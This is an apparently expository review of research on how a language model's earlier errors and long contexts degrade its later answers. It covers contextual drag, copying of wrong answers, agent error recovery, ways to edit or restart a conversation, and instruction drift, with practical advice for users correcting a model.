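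Prediction alone could produce this effect. In an invented example, 95% of writers are careful and make errors in 1% of their sentences, while the other 5% are careless and make errors in 30% of theirs. Before reading anything, a reader should expect an error in the first sentence with probability 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 2.5%. If that sentence does contain an error, the probability that the writer is careless rises to about 61%, and the probability of an error in the next sentence rises to about 19%. A model that is good at continuing documents should have learned to make similar inferences, and would apply them to its own replies too.

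*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task so easy that errors could not come from a lack of knowledge or a bad plan. The model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the user named one word, and the model looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total without writing out any working.

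Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model had a constant 1% error rate, the number of turns it could complete before its chance of a flawless run fell to one half would be

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69

The accuracy of Qwen3 32B, the best performer in this test, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make all later turns count as wrong.

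A longer conversation contains more text and more mistakes, and either could explain the decline. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what fraction of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. They then raised the fraction of errors without changing the length, so any further decline had to come from the errors.

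Both causes lowered accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the researchers added errors to the history.

Larger models stayed much more accurate as the conversation grew longer. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct. They still became less accurate as the share of errors in the history grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, which leads them to make more mistakes when the text is already full of them.

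Reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors in Qwen3 models, which were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary models asked to write out their steps still became less accurate as errors accumulated. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to complete the task rather than continue the pattern, or that the software may have protected them by removing their working from earlier turns. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

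Asking models to check their previous total on each turn helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy then fell more sharply. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, though this suits tasks like the running total, where little depends on much earlier turns.

The evidence from real agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent tests, looking for descriptions of agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent can also repeat mistakes for other reasons, such as lacking a tool that would solve the problem, and nobody removed the earlier mistakes to see whether the agent would then succeed.

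### Why reasoning helped in only one of the experiments

The two results on reasoning models look contradictory. In one experiment, a hundred turns of wrong totals did not affect Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. In the other, also with reasoning on, a single failed solution lowered Qwen3 32B's score on AIME 2025 by more than 20 points.

The tasks probably explain the difference. In the running-total task, the method is clear and the user's messages contain everything the model needs, so it can work out the answer without consulting its earlier replies, as the reasoning models seem to have done. On a competition problem, the model has no sure method. The draft is an attempt at the same question, some of its steps may be right, and the prompt includes an instruction to read it closely. A model may also accept an assumption in the draft for the same reasons that another model made it.

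If this is right, a reasoning model should be able to recover from past lapses in routine work such as deleting temporary files, where the rule is clear and the model can see what is in the folder. It is more likely to stay stuck on a bug it has already misdiagnosed, because it has to come up with a different idea. This is a prediction, since neither experiment tested coding agents in this way.

### How often a wrong answer is a copy

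A model that repeats a mistake might be copying its earlier answer, or it might be prone to that mistake anyway. To distinguish the two, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, gave seven small open models four-option questions from GPQA. Each question came with a history in which the user had already asked it several times and the model had always given the same wrong answer. The researchers picked that answer at random from the three wrong options, then counted how many of the model's new wrong answers matched it. Without copying, about a third would match by chance.

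They also measured how varied the answers were, by asking each question 50 times and computing the *entropy* of the answers:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of attempts that chose option *i*. Entropy is 2 if a model spreads its answers evenly over four options, 1 if it splits them evenly between two, and 0 if it gives the same answer every time. The table shows five of the seven models.

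| Model | Wrong answers that copy, after 2 mistakes | After 10 mistakes | Entropy with no mistakes | After 10 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 45% | 98% | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Gemma2 9B | 70% | 99% | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 77% | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.02 |

After ten repetitions, nearly all the wrong answers from most of these models were copies. Nam and colleagues describe the fall in entropy as rising confidence, but confidence here means only that the model gives the same answer each time. A user who asks again and gets the same reply could easily mistake the repetition for evidence that the answer is right.

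An incorrect answer in the earlier turns also lowered the accuracy of stronger models, by an average of 37% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of 43 geometry problems. A model's ability to solve a problem on its own poorly predicted whether it would resist the wrong answer.

The models also tended to copy earlier answers that were correct. In 50 attempts at one programming problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 27 different programs. After a history in which it had apparently given the same working solution five times, it wrote the same program in all 50 attempts.

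The user never objected in any of these tests. Someone who asks the same question five times and accepts the same reply each time may seem to want that reply again. A correction would presumably reduce the copying, though the results Cheng's team got with labelled drafts suggest that the copying would not always stop.

Nam and colleagues also trained three of the small models with reinforcement learning on questions that had wrong answers planted in the context. After three earlier mistakes, Gemma2 2B got 34% of the GPQA questions right, compared with 4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Qwen3 4B hardly improved on that test, from 16% to 18%. The training also did not reliably help models across a series of their own attempts. It taught them to disregard planted errors, which is useful only if they can solve the problem.

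### When an earlier mistake comes with its repair

Earlier mistakes do not always make later ones worse. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, October 2026) analyzes 1,259 runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents and used desktop programs. The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. Language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. Of 1,403 errors, the agents recovered from 725 (52%) without outside help, usually within two or three steps.

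The researchers then paired each error that an agent had recovered from with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs:

| Later error | Pairs | Agent recovered from the later error |
|---|---|---|
| Same type as the earlier one | 200 | 76.0% |
| Different type | 413 | 47.5% |
| All | 613 | 56.8% |

For instance, an agent that had typed into the wrong box and corrected it usually also recovered the next time it made that mistake. In 79.4% of the pairs of same-type mistakes where the researchers could measure both recoveries, the second recovery took no more steps than the first.

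This is compatible with contextual drag, because the history contains both the mistake and the actions that fixed it, and a model that continues in line with its context can repeat those actions too. The failed drafts and wrong totals in the other experiments came without any repair to imitate. An agent also sees a new screen or message after each action, which can reveal an error that a model working alone on a mathematics problem would miss.

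Duan and colleagues conclude that recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later, similar ones, but their data cannot establish this. Some types of error are easier to undo, so an agent that recovered from one such error would probably have recovered from the next without having seen the first. The study has no comparison group of same-type errors without an earlier recovery. The pairs of errors also overlap, so a run with many similar errors is counted many times. None of the agents received a correction from a user.

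In each of the 200 same-type pairs, the agent made a mistake, fixed it, and later made the same kind of mistake in the same run. Having the first repair in its context may have helped the agent fix the second mistake, but did not prevent it. An agent that deleted its leftover files after a complaint could likewise leave new files behind after the next task, then remove them promptly when it notices them or the user complains again.

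## Removing the mistake from the conversation

Because a failed attempt can pull the next one towards it, people often advise starting a new chat or editing the mistake out of the history. The options run from removing everything to removing nothing:

1. Retry from a clean context that holds only the original request.
2. Delete the failed turn and keep the rest.
3. Replace the model's earlier replies with neutral text or short summaries.
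4. Keep the failed turn and add a note about what went wrong.

### Retrying from a clean context

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) puts the case for a clean start as a formula. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*₀ from a clean context and *p*₁ when the context contains an earlier failure. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is then

clean restarts: 1 − (1 − *p*₀)ᴷ

retries in one context: 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)ᴷ⁻¹

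The paper takes *p*₀ = 0.761 and *p*₁ = 0.113 from results on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported bugs in real software. With these values, three clean attempts would solve 98.6% of the tasks, while three attempts in one context would solve 81.2%. But these percentages are calculated, and the calculation treats every task as equally hard. If an agent cannot solve 20% of the tasks, restarts cannot take it past 80%.

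In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) ran the comparison on 378 short programming tasks, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. When a program failed its tests, the model had up to eight more attempts. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end.

| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
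| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, and an instruction to explain the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Fresh attempts did best at the two smaller model sizes, but the differences at 7 billion parameters could be due to chance. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started fresh. Adding solved examples from other tasks made no difference, so extra text alone does not explain the harm.

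The penalty was largest for the models that were already worst at the tasks. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B lost 13.8 points when it saw its failed program and a bare notice of failure, while the largest Qwen model lost 1.9. Current models may therefore lose very little on tasks this simple. The design also favors varied attempts, because tests checked every attempt and only one had to pass. A user without such tests would have to check each new program by hand.

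A restart also throws away whatever the current attempt has achieved. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, point out that with *r* steps left, it pays only if

*R*(*r*) > *C*(*t*, *r*)

where *R* is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds in *r* steps and *C* is the chance that the current attempt, already *t* steps in, does so. They collected 194 coding-agent runs on 19 bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, and used recorded runs to estimate the effect of restarting unfinished attempts partway through. Success rose by 2.29 points with one model, entirely because of a single failed attempt, and fell by 42.29 points with another.

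Those attempts were still in progress, and some would have succeeded. Restarting is more attractive when a user corrects a finished answer, because the user already knows that it failed. But Jain and Vedam also tried clearing the conversation while keeping the edited files, and this did not raise the success rate either.

### Deleting the failed turn

Deleting only the failed turn returns the model to the context that produced the failure. Gumaan (2026) tested this in *Feedback That Backfires* with Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, on 24 tool-calling tasks. The model used *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token, so the same context produces the same output.

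| What the context held after a failed action | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| The action and its error message | 42% | 31% |
| The same, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| A description of the failure instead of the action | 33% | 16% |
| Neither the action nor the error message | 33% | 80% |

Deleting the mistake from the conversation made the model repeat it far more often. Describing the failure without quoting the action roughly halved the repeats, although that drop could be chance, and the model did not solve more tasks. The instruction helped the model solve four more tasks without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan does not settle why.

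With greedy decoding, the models Verma tested wrote the same program every time. Verma's fresh attempts differed from one another because the models instead sampled their tokens at random. Chat assistants usually sample this way too, so a deleted mistake would not return as predictably as it would with greedy decoding.

Still, a model given the same request is as likely to make the mistake as it was the first time. A user who deletes a turn where an agent left temporary files should also change the request, for example by adding "delete every file you create for testing". In chat interfaces that let users edit an earlier message, editing the request can also remove the turn with the mistake.

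### Replacing the model's replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, regenerate later replies in real conversations with less of the history. Another model, GPT-5, compared the results. Cutting each earlier reply to one sentence often gave answers at least as good as those from the full history. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and deleting everything before the current message lowered it a lot. A new chat therefore works better if the user includes the earlier requirements.

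A model acting as judge found that 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. Most often, GPT-5.2 kept following its earlier reply after the user had corrected it or added details. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge found no carry-over in the 96 cases they retested. This rules out length as the cause, but it does not show that the new replies were good, because unrelated text contains nothing to carry over. In one new reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" that the researchers had inserted.

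*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measured whether such edits make answers more accurate. The researchers used finished conversations in which a simulated user had revealed a task piece by piece to one of five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They kept the user's messages, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

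The gain did not come from shortening the conversation. On a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with a single "Acknowledged" and 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of the original reply.

The small average hides large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to functions but fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained code worth building on. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149 across all tasks. On tasks with a pass or fail result, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). At those rates, it pays when the chance that the current answer is wrong exceeds

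0.147 / (0.509 + 0.147) ≈ 22%

After a justified correction, the conversation almost certainly contains a mistake, so removing it is likely to help. Software that routinely cleared the history would also damage many conversations that were going well.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time and had the model regenerate all the later ones. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. On average across conversations, 57.6% of replacements changed nothing, 31.5% helped and 10.8% made the result worse. Each conversation had about six replies to replace, so some conversations would have improved by chance. A reply's distance from the end barely predicted whether replacing it would help.

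The user's messages also stayed fixed in all these tests. A real user who had received a different reply might have written something else.

### When the error is still in the files

An agent's mistake can also leave a wrong value in a database or a stray file in a folder, and editing the conversation does not fix either. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents partway through their tasks, edited the history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over.

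In one experiment, an agent had to find and save a series of values and had saved a wrong one. At each of 319 frozen points, the researchers left the wrong value in place and measured how many of the next two or three unfinished items a new agent got right. With the history unedited, it got 50% right. When they rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, the figure fell to 44%. When they left the error visible and added a true note with the correct value, it rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

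The rewritten history and the true note both contained the correct value, so seeing it was not enough. A likely explanation is that the rewritten history marked the item as finished, which gave the agent no reason to return to it. But the two edits also differed in where the value appeared and who seemed to have written it. In a further test, a note that identified the wrong value without giving the right one had no clear effect, just as "that's wrong" had little effect in Tran's trivia test.

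Another experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. An agent had just changed some data, and the researchers independently varied whether the change was actually in the data and whether the app's message reported success or failure. The table shows how often the new agent completed the whole task across 1,040 runs.

| Message in the history | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
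| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

A true message gave better results in both columns. On tasks where the change added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added the record again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The messages differed in detail as well as truth, so the false claim may not account for the whole effect. The effect went in the same direction in most of the other models tested and was clear in six of the eight models overall.

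If someone edits a transcript to show that an agent deleted `debug.log`, but the file is still in the folder, the agent will probably leave it there. Software that condenses a long session could introduce the same kind of false statement, although Pakhomov and colleagues did not test such software.

One way around the problem is to restore the files along with the conversation. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent return the conversation and files to an earlier point and adds a note about what it tried. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini completed more with this system than when they carried on or restarted from the beginning with notes. The system restores only files in the agent's working folder, so it cannot unsend an email or reverse a payment.

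### Keeping the failure and adding a note

Deleting a failed exchange can also remove a signal that the model should stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, November 2026) compared ways of telling 13 open models that a tool call had failed. Depending on the error, the right response was to repeat the call, change a value in it, or stop and tell the user. A note described the failure and gave the right response. In one version, the software deleted the failed call and its error message and attached the note to the user's earlier request. In another, it kept both and added the same note after them as a new user message.

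When the right response was to stop, Llama 3.3 70B stopped 95% of the time with no edit, 2% with the failed call deleted, and 100% with the call kept and the new message added. Llama 3.1 8B failed in the same way, and it did not stop in any of 60 cases even when told "Do not call any tool again". Excluding these two models, the versions differed by at most 0.2 points on average. The problem is therefore specific to some models, and follow-up tests suggest that both the missing exchange and the missing new message contributed to it.

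Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. In both Qwen models they tested, keeping the failed call and adding the note raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points over the unedited conversation. For Qwen3.6 27B, the share was 58% with the call kept and 46% with it deleted. For Qwen3.6 35B, the difference between keeping and deleting the call was too small to be conclusive. Because the note gave the right action, these results show how well the models follow a good correction, not how well they diagnose an error.

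### Repairs that come undone

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) examined what happens after an agent has damaged something. They collected 129 errors that agents had made in ordinary test runs, restored the history and data to their state just after each error, and had up to 12 models continue from there. On average, the models corrected 2% of the errors, whether they had no help, were told that an error had occurred, or were told where it was. With a repair plan, they corrected 11%. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21% without help and 43% with a plan. At least 15 of the errors could not be fixed, which lowers all these rates.

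Some of the corrections did not last. On BFCL, a benchmark in which a scripted user asks for a series of changes to stored data, agents with a plan corrected the error in 84 runs and later undid the correction in 13 of them (15%). On the other two benchmarks, they undid it in 4 of 58 and 1 of 26 such runs. Even when the test software made the correction itself, the agents undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

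A model can also complete a task without repairing its mistake. Another 84 runs passed AppWorld's own test of success, but 40 of them left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. To know whether a correction held, a user has to check the files or records directly, both right after the fix and at the end of the session.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

Since most of Li's single replacements achieved nothing, it would help to know which turn to change. In October 2026, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, introduced a method for this called *Loci*. It applies to conversations in which an assistant narrows down what the user wants from a list of possibilities. Each answer rules out some of them, and a misread answer can rule out the right one. When the user rejects the assistant's proposal, Loci gives every earlier turn *i* a score:

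*c*ᵢ = sum of *b*(*x*) over all possibilities *x* that turn *i* ruled out

Here *b*(*x*) is the estimated probability that the user wants *x*. It is lower if many turns would have to be wrong for *x* to be right.

Suppose a travel assistant has proposed the wrong flight, and three others could be the right one. Flights A and B, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, conflict only with the assistant's reading of turn 2. Flight C, with probability 0.2, conflicts with its readings of turns 1 and 3. The reading of turn 2 therefore scores 0.8, and the readings of turns 1 and 3 score 0.2 each. Loci removes readings with high scores, asks the user to confirm those with medium scores, and keeps those with low scores.

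Morosini and colleagues tested this on guessing games played by Llama 3.1 8B. After a wrong guess, starting again took another 42 exchanges on average, checking the most recent readings first took 20, and using Loci took 8. Llama was worse than Loci at finding Llama's errors. When the suspect turns were checked with the same procedure, Loci's ranking of them led to 41% fewer exchanges than Llama's own ranking.

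In dialogues about requirements such as a hotel's price and area, starting again took only 3.2 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for Loci, because the user could quickly repeat the few facts that mattered. Loci also needs a complete list of what the user might want, which doesn't exist for most coding or writing tasks, so in those tasks the user has to find the faulty turn by reading the conversation.

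### Choosing between the options

Starting a new chat is useful when the model is stuck on a wrong approach, such as when an agent keeps blaming time zones for a date bug. Little in the failed attempt is worth keeping, and the program's tests can check each new attempt. Before starting the new chat, the user should undo the agent's faulty edits to the code. The first message should contain the correction and any requirements from the old conversation.

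Editing or deleting a turn is better when the mistake is recent and confined to one reply, and the earlier conversation has details that would take long to repeat. It works only if the turn left nothing in files or records, and the user should also change the request. Short summaries make sense in a long conversation about loosely related questions. They are riskier when the next step depends on the exact wording or code of an earlier reply.

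For the temporary files, the user should keep the failed turn and add a note, because the record of what the agent created helps it find what to delete. A useful note would say that `test_dates.py` and `debug.log` are still in the folder, and ask the agent to delete them now and to delete any other files it creates for testing. If the system can restore files and conversation together, the user could rewind instead, but that would also undo the bug fix unless they pick a point after the fix and before the agent created the files.

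## How instructions lose their hold

An agent can stop cleaning up after its tasks even though the instruction to do so is still in its context. Researchers use the term *instruction drift* when a model follows an instruction less reliably as the context after it grows. In long sessions, the software may also summarise the context to save space and leave the instruction out of the summary.

### How attention works

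A language model uses *attention* to bring information from earlier tokens into its next prediction. At each step it gives every earlier token a relevance score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information held at those tokens. Many components called *attention heads* do this in parallel, each with its own way of scoring. If token *j* has the score *s*ⱼ, its weight is

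*α*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ)

Attention weights add up to 1, and an instruction shares this total with everything written after it. If a head gave every token the same score, a correction of *P* tokens followed by *t* others would get *P*/(*P* + *t*) of the weight. A 20-token correction would get 1% after 1,980 more tokens and 0.04% after 50,000.

Real heads do not score all tokens equally. If each token of the correction scores higher than the rest by Δ, its share becomes

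*P*exp(Δ) / (*P*exp(Δ) + *t*)

With 20 tokens of correction and 50,000 after it, a Δ of about 7.8 would bring the correction's share back to one half. So a trained model can still make good use of a distant instruction if something in the current text makes that instruction score highly. The advantage the instruction needs grows with the length of the context.

### Measuring drift in a conversation

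In an early and influential test, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system message, such as "Always reply in French". To test whether a chatbot still followed its system message in a given round, they replaced what the other chatbot had said with a standard question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the reply, using a language detector's confidence that it was in French when that was the instruction.

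Over 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its instruction. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the replies. GPT-3.5 drifted too.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues added up the attention weights on the system message in a smaller Llama 2 model. The total stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next, a pattern they call *attention decay*. Simple dilution doesn't explain this pattern, because it would lower the total steadily with every token, whoever wrote it. They suggest that the model's own text stays close to what is already in the context, while the other party's messages bring in new material that draws attention away.

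Attention to the system message and obedience to it could decline together without one causing the other, and the researchers present the link as a hypothesis. They tested it by increasing the model's attention to the system message. If the message has a share *π* of the attention, their method, *split-softmax*, raises it to *π*ᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This made the model more obedient but lowered its score on a general knowledge test. For the same drop in that score, split-softmax did at least as well as repeating the system message, although repetition worked better late in the conversation.

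### What later work adds

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the fading more directly in small models. Each model read the same human-written text after two different prompts, and Xiang compared the hidden states along that text, where any difference had to come from the prompt. After *t* tokens, the difference was roughly proportional to *t*^(−*α*), with *α* between about 0.55 and 0.7 in most layers of the trained models. At *α* = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when the text gets ten times longer.

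When Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores to offset the dilution, the fading stopped or reversed, which supports attention as the cause. But he also found that attention weights alone are a misleading guide to how much information gets through, because models often put a lot of weight on the first token, which carries little information about the prompt. A mild boost to the instruction's scores made models follow it better but also echo its wording in their replies.

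The design leaves out the way that following an instruction can reinforce it. In a real conversation, if a model has been replying in French, its earlier replies make further French more likely. An instruction that affects every reply should therefore last longer than one that applies only now and then, such as one to delete files at the end of a task.

Newer models still drift, though apparently less. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites 2026 work by Robinette and colleagues in which compliance fell across several model families as conversations got longer. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit on the second and third turns, as conflicting style requests accumulated. It recovered when a reminder on the fourth turn repeated the original limits. GPT-4.1 kept to the limits throughout. According to *DIAL* (2026), training on long contexts reduces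 drift.

### The same request in pieces

A long conversation can also go wrong because the user gives requirements one at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 complete instructions, split each into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The tasks included programming, database queries, school mathematics and summaries.

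In one example, the user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that responds before the last message will answer three hours. The last message then works as a correction. Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours.

When an instruction was split across several messages, scores averaged 39% lower across 15 models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Models kept 95.1% of their original score when all the pieces came in a single message, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop. The two reasoning models lost about as much as the rest.

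Laban and Hayashi ran every task ten times to separate lost ability from lost reliability. They define *aptitude* as the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, close to the model's best, and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task, but their scores varied much more from run to run.

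These definitions tend to count a drop in performance as unreliability rather than lost aptitude, because four of the six tasks are scored as pass or fail. A model that passed all ten runs with the full instruction but only three of ten in conversation would have an aptitude of 100 in both settings. Its whole loss would count as unreliability, though to a user who tried only once it would look like a loss of ability.

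The obvious remedy is to repeat the requirements. The table shows the average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

| How the user gave the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message with all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |

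In both the second and last rows, the final message contains every requirement, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the last row, where a conversation came before that message. The model had just read the instruction, so it had not faded. Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on those answers. This resembles contextual drag, and it means that a reminder alone is not always enough to correct the model.

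### Whether the user's intent explains the loss

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this diagnosis. They argue that a model with half a request is right to guess what a typical user would want, because training rewards helpful answers over repeated questions. The trouble comes when this user wants something else. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess and simply reveals the next piece, and the model may take that as approval. They write the chance of a reply *R* in the context *C* as a sum over the user's possible intentions *I*:

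*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

In one account, a model's performance depends on its ability to infer the user's intention and its ability to carry out a known intention. According to this account, only the ability to infer intention suffers in conversation, and a larger model cannot fix this because the missing information isn't in the context.

To test this, researchers added a *mediator*, a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for a second model to carry out. The mediator follows rules drawn from a few failed conversations. When requests were given one piece per turn, GPT-5.2's score fell from above 90% to 48.5%, and the mediator brought it back to 72.6%. The mediator also raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 53.6% to 73.9%. A memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised it only to 56.5%, so forgotten facts were not the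 main problem.

The theory fits the middle of these conversations better than the end. While some requirements are missing, nobody could be sure what the user wants. After the last turn, the context contains all of them, but models still do poorly, even though they do well when they read the same requirements in one message.

The mediator experiment also fits both explanations. The second model receives the rewritten request without the earlier wrong answers, and one of the mediator's published rules is to ignore the assistant's replies. The mediator's success could come from a better reading of the user's intent, from removing the wrong answers, or from both. Liu and colleagues did not test a version that keeps the old answers alongside the rewritten request, which would help separate the two effects.

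The two accounts lead to similar advice for someone correcting a model. A user who says nothing about a wrong assumption may seem to accept it, so it helps to reject the assumption openly. If that fails, one complete request in a new conversation is likely to work better than another partial correction.

### Actions due at the end

Instructions can also fail within a single reply, while the context is still short. Psychologists use the term *prospective memory* for remembering to do something at the right moment later, such as posting a letter on the way home. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) looked for similar lapses in o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

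One experiment used 90 writing requests, each with a formatting rule that a program could check, and tested them with and without a second task, such as a trivia question, arithmetic problems or an article to summarise. Without the second task, the models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. Adding it lowered compliance by 1 to 20 percentage points, and five arithmetic problems caused the largest drop.

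The kind of rule mattered a great deal. The table shows the change in compliance, in percentage points, when one arithmetic problem was added.

| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an exact phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Put the whole reply in JSON, a data format | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid certain words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Each figure is based on only six requests, tested in three runs, but the model mostly obeyed the simple prohibitions. Mittal suggests that a ban on commas applies at every token, so the model has to obey it repeatedly. A closing phrase is needed only once, after hundreds of tokens about something else.

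Some of these failures may be misunderstandings. The prompt asked for, say, an essay ending with a certain phrase, and then added "Additionally, please also complete the following" and an arithmetic problem. A model could reasonably end the essay with the phrase and then solve the problem. The program would mark that as a failure because the phrase no longer ended the whole reply. This ambiguity doesn't arise when the instruction is a ban on commas.

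Mittal also made the rule more prominent by adding a heading that marked it as important and a closing reminder to follow all formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. However, these prompts left out the original writing request, so the models had less to do and their replies were shorter. It is therefore unclear how much the reminder itself helped.

A second experiment gives a fairer comparison because it used matched prompts with and without the closing reminder, each containing one to five rules. The reminder raised the share of replies that obeyed every rule by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. With only ten prompts in each condition, the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20. A general reminder seems to help much less with a list of rules than with a single rule.

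Deleting temporary files at the end of a task is one such action. The user can make the model more likely to do it by saying when to do it as well as what to do: "before you report that the task is done, list the files you created and delete them". Repeating that sentence at the end of the next request puts it close to the reply it is meant to affect.

### Prohibitions that name what they forbid

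Many corrections take the form "don't do X". To forbid something, the user usually has to name it, and naming a word can make a language model more likely to produce it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) describes two opposing influences. *Semantic pressure* is the probability that the model would write the forbidden word without the prohibition. *Constraint pressure* is how strongly the prohibition pushes the model away from that word.

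Rana tested Qwen2.5 7B on 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" He then asked them again with an instruction not to use that word, and sampled 16 answers to each.

| Probability of the word without the prohibition | Questions | Answers that used it despite the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21.4% |
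| 60% to 80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

The more natural the forbidden word, the more often the prohibition failed. Even so, Rana's averages for successes and failures imply that the prohibition cut the word's probability by about 56 percentage points in the group where the word was most natural. In the group where it was least natural, the prohibition made almost no difference on average.

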